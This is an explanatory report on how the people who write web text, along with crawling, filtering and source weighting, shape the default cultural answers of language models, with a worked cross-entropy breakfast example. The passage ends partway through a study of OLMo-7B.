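# How the writers of web text shape what language models treat as normal

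## How language models learn from text, and what "bias" means here

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that learn to produce text from what people have already written. A fairly narrow part of humanity wrote most of the text these models learn from, and researchers have argued for some years about whether the models' answers present those writers' habits as facts about everyone.

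If a model says people usually have eggs for breakfast, an American reader will see nothing odd in it. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) asked six models what people usually have for breakfast and gave four possible answers: eggs (the American one), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (the United Kingdom). It also asked 303 other questions about food, family and leisure. Country names were removed from all the questions, and the options for each question came from different places among twelve countries or regions. After a correction for how often each place appeared among the options, British answers made up 18.2% of the choices and American answers 17.0%, while Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers made up 3.0% each. An equal split would have given each place 8.3%. These totals show which way the models lean when they have to pick one option and cannot reply that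 it depends on the country. A real user who asks about breakfast may well get a fuller answer.

A default answer is what a model says when the prompt (the text the user types in) does not specify a country, a group or a point of view. It does not have to be American. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models pictures and asked for a temperature, a distance or a speed, with no hint of where the user lived. When asked to guess the user's country, the models mostly replied with some form of "unknown", but the country they named most often was the United States. Yet the same models gave their measurements mostly in metric units, which Americans mostly don't use. How often the units appear in web text doesn't neatly explain this either. In the large collections of web text that the researchers searched, metric and imperial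 units of size were about equally common, and about 70% of the mentions of speed units were imperial.

### Predicting the next token

A language model's default breakfast comes from a very simple training exercise repeated an enormous number of times, not from a rule that someone wrote.

The model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It is trained to predict the next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's predictions are more or less random early in training, but later it gives most of the probability to sensible continuations such as "right", "around" and "back".

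CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the procedure with "Mary had a little lamb". Given "Mary", the model assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had". It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that "had" becomes more probable after "Mary". Next, the model predicts the word after "Mary had". No human has to mark the predictions, because the text already contains the right answers.

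This stage is called pretraining. It is the first and longest part of a model's training, and the body of text it uses is called the corpus. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* reports that the company's datasets contain trillions of tokens. Much of the text developers use comes from the web, where English is by far the most common language. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) reports that English makes up 42% of one recent release of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, followed by Russian at 6.5%.

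In pretraining, a language model learns to predict whatever the writer wrote next, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the text is true. The model can still learn facts this way, because writers often write true things. Given the opening "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", it will continue with "Kate Winslet", because that is how such sentences continue. But if most sentences about what "people" eat come from writers whose neighbours eat eggs, the model will learn in the same way that people eat eggs, and it will say so in the same tone. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether it is a fact or a reflection of who wrote the text.

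A language model writes an answer one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. How the software picks affects what users read. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after "For breakfast people usually have" a model gives eggs 40%, porridge 35% and everything else 25%. If the software draws at random in those proportions, four users in ten will read about eggs. If it always takes the most probable token, all ten will. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. Arora and colleagues set it to zero, so the software always takes the most probable token and a slight preference produces the same output as a strong one. More generally, San Martín notes that models favour probable outputs, so a pattern that dominates the corpus can take up an even larger share of the answers than it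 did of the text.

### From base model to chat model

A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model. It continues documents, which makes it awkward to talk to. As CSET explains, if the prompt is "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", working code is likely to follow, because code comes next in documents like that. If the prompt is a polite request for the same function, the base model will probably not give a useful reply. It might follow the breakfast question with four more survey questions, since questions on the web often come in lists.

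Post-training turns the base model into the kind of chat model people use. The model learns how to behave as an assistant from example answers and from ratings of its own answers. OpenAI describes the aim as aligning the model with human values and preferences, a description that doesn't specify whose. The raters follow a company's instructions, and San Martín argues that their judgements often rest on North American norms. OpenAI also trains partly on synthetic data, which its own models generate, so an older model's defaults may carry over to a newer one.

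This makes it hard to trace where a model's defaults come from. When a chat model favours eggs and toast, both the corpus and the post-training contributed to the answer, and we can't tell from the answer alone how much each did. Arora and colleagues attribute their result to imbalance in the training data. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only chat models and looked only at the models' choices, so the experiment would have come out the same if the raters were responsible.

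### Three meanings of bias

People who argue about whether a model is biased are often measuring it against different things.

Population bias is a gap between a model's answers and the answers that the world's people would give. Measuring it requires deciding how much weight to give each place. Arora and colleagues weight their twelve places equally, and by that standard their models chose Chinese answers slightly too often, at 9.8% against an equal share of 8.3%. But more than half of the people in those places live in China, so by population the models chose Chinese answers far too rarely.

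Factual bias is a gap between a model's answers and the facts. For example, Americans often have eggs for breakfast, but the claim that "people usually have eggs for breakfast" is false of most people. The error comes only from leaving out the country, which is a large part of why such errors are easy to miss.

Fairness bias is a gap between a model's answers and a norm about how people ought to be treated, such as equality between men and women. Somebody has to choose and defend that norm, because it can't be looked up in a survey or encyclopedia.

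An answer can be biased in one of these senses but not in another. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave five models questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. One item asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, chose "never justified". So did 91% of respondents in New Zealand, but only 23% of those in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between "never" and "always justified". The model therefore has a large population bias relative to Tajik opinion, but no fairness bias relative to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Closing the gap with Tajikistan would require making the model more tolerant of wife-beating. "Never justified" would be a factual error if the user had asked what most Tajiks think, but no statistic could show it to be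 wrong if the user had asked what is right.

### WEIRD people and WEIRD models

That paper's title borrows a label from psychology. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) to describe the societies that most of psychology's research subjects come from. They cited a count showing that 96% of subjects in the leading journals of six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. The United States alone supplied 68% of subjects. In the leading social psychology journal, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Researchers nonetheless tended to describe their findings as being about "people" in general.

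A narrow sample does little harm if people are much the same everywhere, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues reviewed studies that compared societies on matters from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning, and found that psychologists could not safely assume either condition. Results varied a good deal between populations, and WEIRD subjects were often at one extreme. The researchers still expected people to have a lot in common, but complained that psychologists could not tell what was shared while they studied so few kinds of people.

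With language models, much as in psychology, somebody generalises from a narrow group to "people" without naming the group. Many of the psychology articles gave only the age and sex of their subjects, and a chatbot's answer includes no information about the writers whose text the model learned from. But the label WEIRD needs some care, because it combines five properties that do not always occur together. Japan and Taiwan, for example, score high on Zhou and colleagues' combined index but are not Western. Calling a model WEIRD is also a claim about population bias only.

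Zhou and colleagues examined how fairness changes as that bias falls. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely its answers matched those of the country's respondents. The match improved with a country's WEIRDness, most clearly for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and least for BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages. They also measured the share of answers that conflicted with the Universal Declaration, which was lowest for GPT-4 (11.9%) and highest for BLOOM (15.6%).

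This is only thin evidence of a trade-off between representing the world and respecting rights. GPT-3.5 (13.9%) and Qwen, a much less WEIRD Chinese model (14.0%), scored almost the same. Under the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, GPT-3.5 did worst of all five models. The judges were language models, including GPT-4 and BLOOM, and they disagreed with the human verdict in about 9% of the cases the researchers checked, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models. GPT-3.5 didn't consistently support women's rights either, since it also agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time. The wife-beating question still supports the narrower point that a model can move closer to the world's opinions while moving further from a norm of fairness.

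### Where a bias comes from

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted biases into three kinds by origin, and many researchers still use their terms. Preexisting bias already exists in society and enters a system, intentionally or not, through the people and institutions that shape it. Technical bias comes from the technology's limits and the way it works. A rule that always picks the most probable token might be an example. Emergent bias arises only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected. Friedman and Nissenbaum used "bias" only for discrimination that is both systematic and unfair, so their subject was fairness bias.

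In their scheme, a breakfast default that a model picked up from American writers is preexisting bias. If a school in Ethiopia adopted a chatbot built for offices in Chicago, the mismatch would be emergent bias. In this report, though, "emergent" means that nobody programmed the pattern in, so the breakfast default is emergent too.

Researchers can agree on all of this and still disagree about the defaults. Some hold that the text is the source, because a model trained to predict what people wrote will pick up what they took for granted. Others blame post-training, in which a few companies and their raters decide which of many possible answers an assistant should give. Others hold that a model has no single default, because the corpus contains many voices and which one the model follows depends on the prompt. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven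 Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a user who has told the model they are British. The model answers a question about literature with Shakespeare when the user asks in English and with Cervantes when the user asks in Spanish. Sceptics reply that the tests mislead, because a forced choice between four letters creates a preference that ordinary conversation would not show. Some also argue that the models' associations, meaning their learned tendencies for one word or idea to make another more probable, are largely accurate, and that much of what critics call bias therefore describes the world correctly. This last view is compatible with the text being the source. It is a defence against the charge of factual bias, but it leaves the question of fairness open.

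## Who writes the text, and whose text is kept

The text a model learns from has gone through four rounds of selection. First, only some people publish on the web. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, then fetches some of what they publish. Filters discard much of what the crawler fetched, and developers decide how often the model sees each remaining source.

### Who publishes

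Roughly a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet, and most of them live in poorer countries. Many internet users write mainly on social media, and big platforms such as Facebook have long blocked Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers rely on. The text in a corpus therefore comes disproportionately from people and organisations with their own websites.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) identifies some of the people and organisations behind web text from how they describe themselves. The researchers took English-language pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2020 and 2023 and picked out 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. A program then sorted the sites into individuals' and organisations', using the web address and clues such as how often "I" or "we" appears on the page. It classified three quarters of the sites as belonging to organisations.

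Among the individuals, the largest group of occupations was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, with 1.1 million sites. Production, which includes designers and engineers as well as mechanics, came next with 620,000, followed by community and social service (452,000), computing and mathematics (365,000) and teaching and library work (308,000). These groups overlap because people who named any role named 5.5 on average. They most often called themselves "member", "artist", "director", "designer" and "photographer". Many of these people have a portfolio to show or a service to sell, so they have more reason to keep a website than a farm labourer or a bus driver does.

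Lucy and colleagues also used the places mentioned on about pages to assign a country to 6.5 million of the sites. A manual check suggested that these labels were right about 91% of the time. The United States had 3.0 million sites, or 46%, and the United Kingdom had 12%. India had 5%, slightly more than Canada. Nigeria, where English is the official language, has about forty times as many people as New Zealand but had only 30,000 sites, fewer than half as many.

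Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) made an older and cruder estimate in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, using C4, a corpus that Google made in 2019 from one Common Crawl snapshot. They calculated that about 51.3% of its pages were on servers in the United States and no more than 3.4% were on servers in India. A server's location is weak evidence of where the writer lives, since a shop in Mumbai can rent space on a machine in Virginia. Writers' descriptions of themselves are better evidence, and they also show that the United States dominates.

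Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* gives 49.5% of websites for August 2026. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) gives almost the same figure, 50.5%, for the million most visited sites. But *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, puts English at only 20% of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese at 19%.

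Part of the gap may come from how each group counts sites with several language versions. OBDILCI counts an average of three versions per site among the million most visited, so English could make up about a fifth of all versions even if most sites offered one in English. OBDILCI also argues that lists of popular sites favour the main European languages, and it puts Chinese at 19% on the whole web but under 3% on the most visited sites. A corpus that is 41% English contains rather less English than the web if W3Techs is right, but if OBDILCI is right, the crawler roughly doubles the English share.

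### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl is a Californian nonprofit with about 18 staff. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. According to Common Crawl, a Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

People sometimes describe the archive as a copy of the internet, which its own staff reject. Stefan Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer. In August 2023 the crawler's database held 25 billion web addresses, far more than a monthly crawl can visit, so it has to choose. Since 2017 it has chosen mostly by a measure called harmonic centrality, which rates a domain (such as wikipedia.org) by how easily one can reach it through links from other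 domains:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain y to domain x, and the sum runs over all other domains y. Suppose ten domains link to a domain directly and another hundred reach it in two steps. Together they add 10 × 1 + 100 × ½ = 60 to its score, and more distant domains add a little more. A domain that no other domain links to scores zero. The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a high score, and it fetches more of that domain's pages.

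Links come from people who have websites, so the measure favours what interests them. Baack argues that it makes text from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. The effect is limited because Common Crawl takes only a sample of pages from each domain, and it cautions that highly ranked domains still tend to be underrepresented in its page counts. It also adjusts the scores to favour addresses it has not visited recently, although about half the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one.

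The location of the crawling machines also biases the data. Common Crawl's machines are in the United States, and multilingual sites tend to send visitors from there the English version. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the archive's pages with its share of the world's speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column below shows the ratio of the two shares.

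| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World's speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but German and Japanese have more pages per speaker, so the crawl doesn't simply favour English or the West. Wealth seems to explain part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it, since Russian has nearly as many pages per speaker as English. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that in the March 2026 crawl, English's share had fallen to 41.06% and Chinese's to 4.99%. The software that labels the pages probably undercounts some languages with non-Latin scripts, so the true gaps may be somewhat smaller.

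Domain endings give a rough idea of which continent web pages come from. In Common Crawl's statistics for 2026, European endings such as .de and .pl account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9% and African ones for 0.6%. Africa's share has doubled from 0.3% in 2017, but the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people. However, 45% of pages are on .com or .net domains, which could come from anywhere, and an African business may well prefer a .com address to a national one.

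Collecting more text does not necessarily bring in more local writers. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) adds labels for culture, language and region to FineWeb, a widely used open corpus that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. A sample of the corpus had almost nothing on several regions, and the full release filled those gaps mostly with English text. In the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa, each region's main non-English languages supply at most 5% of the documents, whereas in Central America and Central Asia they supply most of them. Some of the English text is local, and some addresses outsiders. In Lucy and colleagues' data, the most common topic among North African sites was travel and tours, and a model that learns about a country from tour operators will learn what visitors do there.

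### What the filters keep

Raw web text is full of menus, error messages, spam and pornography, so developers filter it before training on it. A typical pipeline first runs a language filter, which estimates how likely each page is to be in the language the developer wants, such as English, and drops the unlikely ones. It then applies a quality filter.

Some quality filters are lists of rules. DeepMind's rules for its model Gopher drop pages that are too short or too repetitive, or that contain too few common words such as "the" and "of". Other filters are classifiers, small programs that a developer trains to distinguish text chosen as good from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores each web page by how much it resembles the good text, and the developer keeps the pages that score well.

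The pages a classifier keeps depend on the examples of good text used to train it. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. For the Pile, an open corpus, the developers used pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. For its first LLaMA model, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites as references. None of these developers set out to favour a social group. But an upvote on Reddit is a Reddit user's judgement, and once a classifier is trained to recognise upvoted pages, that judgement also determines whether pages no Reddit user ever saw are kept.

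Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's users are not representative of humanity as a whole. Surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, have found for years that most of its editors are men. Pew Research Center surveys of American adults have found that Reddit use is most common among young adults, men and university graduates. Baack calls Reddit's users largely homogeneous and notes that some upvotes come from toxic communities.

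Lucy and colleagues ran the largest test of how much of this taste gets through. They rebuilt ten filters that developers had used: four classifiers, a Wikipedia-based score, the Gopher rules and four language filters. They applied each one to a random page from every site in their collection. For nearly all the filters that give a score, they looked at which pages survive if a developer keeps only the top 10%, and which disappear if the developer drops the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, it would keep 10% of each occupation's pages in the first case and remove 10% in the second.

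| Text that counted as good | Kept most often (top 10%) | Removed most often (bottom 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (GPT-3) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages (the Pile) | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential property specialists 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites (LLaMA) | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
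| Wikipedia alone | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, dental assistants 20% |

The pages a filter keeps fairly clearly reflect the source it was built on. A filter built on Reddit links keeps the pages of people who make games and write software, and one built on Wikipedia keeps the pages of people who might have a Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia filter also removed about a fifth of the pages whose owners called themselves "momma" or "mama". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on all five filters that compare text with a reference source. The correlations were weak, at about 0.17 to 0.23 (1 would be perfect), and the prestige ratings came from Americans.

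Other results suggest that filters do not simply favour the powerful. Individuals did better than organisations on every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. Keeping only the top tenth by the GPT-3-style classifier raised individuals' share of sites from 25% to 37%. Companies' pages tend to be short and repetitive, and many are lists of products. A country's wealth also did not predict its scores once the researchers excluded China.

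The four classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages from the core English-speaking countries than to comparable pages from elsewhere. All the characteristics the researchers measured, including topic, region and page length, together explained only about 12% of the variation in the GPT-3-style scores.

Geography mattered more in the language filters. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though every page had already passed an initial English test. Sites from Eastern Asia are often equipment catalogues, which score badly wherever they come from, but Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers accounted for topic. Some of these pages mix languages or include a translation alongside the English, and others contain names of people, places and products that the software misclassifies as a foreign language.

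In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues had compared more similar texts, all from high school newspapers. According to Lucy and colleagues' summary, the type of filter used for GPT-3 was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. Because all the texts were student journalism, genre explains less of the difference here than it does between a correspondent and a home inspector. This is the best evidence that the filters respond to social background as well as subject matter.

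Most of these filters date from 2019 to 2023, and developers have since adopted other methods. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, still relied on the Gopher rules and a language filter. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe how Hugging Face built the more recent FineWeb-Edu. A large language model scored half a million snippets of FineWeb for educational quality, from 0 to 5. Hugging Face then trained a smaller program to imitate those scores, used it to score hundreds of millions more snippets, and kept those that scored at least 3. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's samples, only 9.7% of FineWeb's text since 2022 scores that high.

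Such a corpus is selected by how educational a model rates each text. If that model was post-trained, some of its raters' preferences could influence what the next model is pretrained on. Nobody seems to have repeated the AboutMe study on this kind of filter, so it isn't clear whether home inspectors and quilters fare any better under it.

### How developers weight the sources

Most developers combine web text with much smaller collections that they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of six corpora, counts about 4.3 billion tokens in its Wikipedia collection and 600 billion in RefinedWeb. If the two were combined unchanged, Wikipedia would make up 0.7% of the total.

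Developers train a model on some sources more often than others. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) gives the figures for GPT-3. Filtered Common Crawl made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the tokens used in training. Pages linked from Reddit made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of those used in training, and Wikipedia's share rose from 0.6% to 3%. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the Reddit-linked pages almost three times, but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

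Reddit's users therefore influenced GPT-3 in two ways, since their links also helped define quality for the Common Crawl portion. GPT-3 is old, and there is no reason to think today's mixtures use the same weights. Developers could also use weighting to give more influence to languages with less text, such as Swahili or Bengali, by showing the model the available text several times, though repeating a few million pages does not add new writers.

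### What is changing the mix

Since 2023 many publishers have tried to keep AI companies from crawling their sites. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may not visit. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. By September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did a quarter of the top thousand.

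News sites block crawlers far more often than shops do, and more factual news sites block them more often than less factual ones. The researchers checked 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among outlets with high factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawler, against 3.7% of those with low factual reporting. By political position, the figures were 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

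The paper also reports that text from strongly partisan sites grew over roughly the same period, with a relative increase of 12% to 55% depending on the comparison. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the change. Professional journalists are among the most educated and Western writers on the web, so losing their text might make a corpus less WEIRD but also less accurate.

State media show a similar shift on a small scale. They account for only about 0.2% of the pages in recent English FineWeb crawls, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Government-controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from about 60% in early 2021 to 93% by mid-2025, as pages from editorially independent public broadcasters nearly disappeared. The independent broadcasters may have started to block crawlers while the controlled outlets did not, but other explanations are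 possible.

The effect of all this on models is easy to overstate. Common Crawl points to a 2025 paper that found that leaving out the sites that opt out does almost no harm to a model's general knowledge. That fits with how often websites repeat one another's facts. The finding is weaker evidence about tone and emphasis, on which default answers depend. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a fall in the educational quality of FineWeb's text and found a slight rise.

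A growing part of the web has no human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how many pages in Common Crawl contain text that a model wrote or edited. The share was 2.2 percentage points higher among English-only pages than among bilingual pages in February 2023, and 12.7 points higher by August 2026, so at least 12.7% of the English-only pages must contain such text by then. The comparison is uncertain because the detection software works better in some languages than in others. If the pattern is real, models are adding English text to the web faster than text in any other language, and newer models can learn older models' defaults from these pages, as they can from synthetic data.

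Common Crawl is trying to collect more text in other languages. Since October 2024, its Web Languages Project has invited speakers of those languages to suggest sites for the crawler to start from. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, reported 67 contributors and more than 4,700 addresses. That is very few compared with the two billion pages crawled each month, though each address can lead the crawler to many others. In February 2026 the organisation also released *CommonLID*, a test of how well software recognises 109 languages, based on over 350,000 lines of web text labelled by volunteers. Better recognition may matter more than the new addresses, because filters discard Hausa pages that are misclassified as noise.

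### English-speaking, Western, educated adults?

Almost everything above describes open corpora, but the leading laboratories do not publish theirs. Baack notes that OpenAI stopped describing its pretraining data with GPT-4, and Meta with Llama 2, citing competition. Several large companies run their own crawlers and can buy text that others can't get. The *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde*, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory's private corpus is more Western than FineWeb, perhaps because it includes such newspapers, or less Western, perhaps because the company has paid for text in other languages. The laboratories all start from much the same web, so their corpora are unlikely to be entirely different.

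For the open corpora, some parts of the usual description of the writers as English-speaking, Western, educated adults are better supported than others. "English-speaking" is the best supported. The crawl contains more than six times as much English as any other language, and many popular filtered versions contain only English. But most of the raw crawl is in other languages, and many people who write in English speak another language at home.

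Good evidence supports calling the English text "Western". Of the sites that Lucy and colleagues could locate, 78% were in North America, Australia, New Zealand or Europe (excluding Eastern Europe). The label fits the rest of the crawl less well, since Japanese and Russian are both heavily overrepresented there.

The evidence that the writers are educated is indirect, because no study here measured their years of schooling. The occupations on personal websites suggest that the writers are well educated, and the school newspaper study suggests that filtering raises the education level of the writers whose text is kept. But the AboutMe results show only a weak link between a writer's status and a filter's score.

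The claim that the writers are adults is mostly an assumption, but a sensible one, because children seldom have websites with an about page. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender on purpose because few people state them on such pages.

The description also leaves out organisations, the most common kind of site owner in the AboutMe data. Shops and auction sites alone make up 18.6% of the million most visited websites. A company's page describes people buying furniture, insuring their homes and booking holidays, and an employee may have written it for customers rather than out of personal conviction. However, site counts don't measure how much text each site contributes, and filters remove many shop pages. Finding out how much this text affects a model's answers takes experiments that vary the corpus.

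## The view that models inherit their writers' associations

The simplest explanation of a model's default answers is that they come from the text it was trained on. On this view, a model can end up biased without anyone intending it or making a mistake.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan gave the first clear demonstration in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), which *Science* published the following year. They used "bias" for any learned association, whether harmless (flowers are pleasant), prejudiced (white Americans' names are more pleasant than black Americans') or an accurate reflection of society. They argued that a machine that learns enough from human language to understand and produce it will also pick up the culture's prejudices.

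Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that people in privileged positions write a disproportionate share of the training text, and that developers' filters increase that share. They concluded that models absorb the "hegemonic worldview", the outlook of a society's dominant groups.

### Why the model matches the corpus

During pretraining, a program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

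L(q) = E[−log q(x)]

Here x is a text drawn from the corpus, q(x) is the probability the model gives to that text, and E is the average over the corpus. With natural logarithms, the loss is zero if the model gives the actual text a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%, so confident mistakes produce a high loss.

The same formula works for the next word in a single context, such as "For breakfast I usually have". Let p(w) be the share of cases in which word w comes next in the corpus, and let q(w) be the model's probability for that word. Then

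L(q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

This is lowest when q equals p, that is, when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies. The proof takes two lines. First subtract the loss of a model that matches the corpus exactly:

L(q) − L(p) = −Σ p(w) log [q(w)/p(w)]

The logarithm of a positive number t is never more than t − 1, and it equals t − 1 only when t = 1. Putting q(w)/p(w) in place of t gives

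L(q) − L(p) ≥ −Σ p(w) [q(w)/p(w) − 1] = Σ p(w) − Σ q(w) = 1 − 1 = 0

So no set of probabilities has a lower loss than the corpus frequencies, and any other set has a higher one. (This assumes that every word follows the context at least once, which keeps the algebra short. The result holds without it.)

The formula contains only how often writers used a word and how probable the model made it. It has no term for who the writers were or whether their sentence stated a fact, a custom or an opinion. Training uses the same procedure to change the parameters for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" as for "cereal" after "For breakfast I usually have".

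Real models never reach the minimum, but there are reasons to expect base models to come close in some respects. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities of a whole class of outputs up or down, training would tend to make that adjustment. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from words to meanings. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. The base models they tested were well calibrated, meaning that when about 70% of a model's answers agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time.

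This support is indirect, because Nakkiran and colleagues compared the models with correct answers to quiz and mathematics questions, not with counts from a corpus. They also found that the match broke down after post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, and when models reasoned step by step before answering. The cross-entropy argument therefore applies to base models. A chat model starts as a base model, but after post-training its probabilities need not match the corpus.

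### The breakfast example

Suppose Group A is 15% of the population but writes 90% of the sentences about breakfast, while Group B is the other 85% and writes the remaining 10%. The two groups eat different breakfasts, and each writes accurately about what it eats.

| | Group A | Group B | Corpus | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 15% | 85% | – | 100% |
| Share of breakfast sentences | 90% | 10% | 100% | – |
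| Cereal | 60% | 5% | 54.5% | 13% |
| Rice | 2% | 70% | 8.8% | 60% |

The corpus figure for cereal is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5%, and for rice it is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 70% = 8.8%. A model with the lowest possible loss learns these numbers. Weighting the groups by their share of the population instead gives about 13% for cereal (0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 5%) and about 60% for rice. So even if every sentence in the corpus is true, the model assigns cereal about six times the probability of rice, while in the population rice is more than four times as common as cereal.

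Even if a model started with the correct population figures, training would adjust its parameters until it no longer gave them. When we group all other foods together, a model that gives the population figures has a loss of 1.63, compared with 0.91 for one that gives the corpus frequencies, because it gives cereal a lower probability than its frequency in the corpus.

If the software always picks the most likely word, the share of answers that mention cereal rises from 54.5% to 100%, assuming no other food is more likely. Rice never appears, even though the model gives it a probability of 8.8%.

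Improvements in the corpus also become hard to see. If a developer doubles the amount of text from group B, so that the group writes 18% of the sentences, the model's probability for rice rises to about 14%, but the software still answers "cereal" every time. With these numbers, group B's text would have to grow eightfold before the answer changed, and then it would switch completely to rice. Always answering "rice" would be closer to what the population eats, but it would hide group A's breakfasts just as completely.

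### What the example leaves out

The example has one context and two foods, but a real model is trained on an enormous number of contexts, most of which appear only once. It can't count what follows each one, so it has to generalise from similar contexts.

Clues in the prompt can reduce the skew. If the prompt is "In group B's country, people usually have", the best prediction is rice, and a capable model can learn that from the 10% of sentences that group B wrote. It can also use weaker clues, such as spelling or the name of a town, to work out which group is likely to be writing. The 54.5% applies only when the prompt gives no clue, so the skew should be worst in default answers. The example ignores post-training and the fact that people write about some of the things they do more often than others.

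But generalisation can also lead a model to apply common associations where they don't belong. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied a real case close to the breakfast example. They gave OLMo-7B, an open model whose corpus anyone can search, openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 continuations about food for each of 110 nationalities and cultures, and did the same for clothing. They had the model's words drawn at random from the likelier ones, so the results don't come from always taking the likeliest word.

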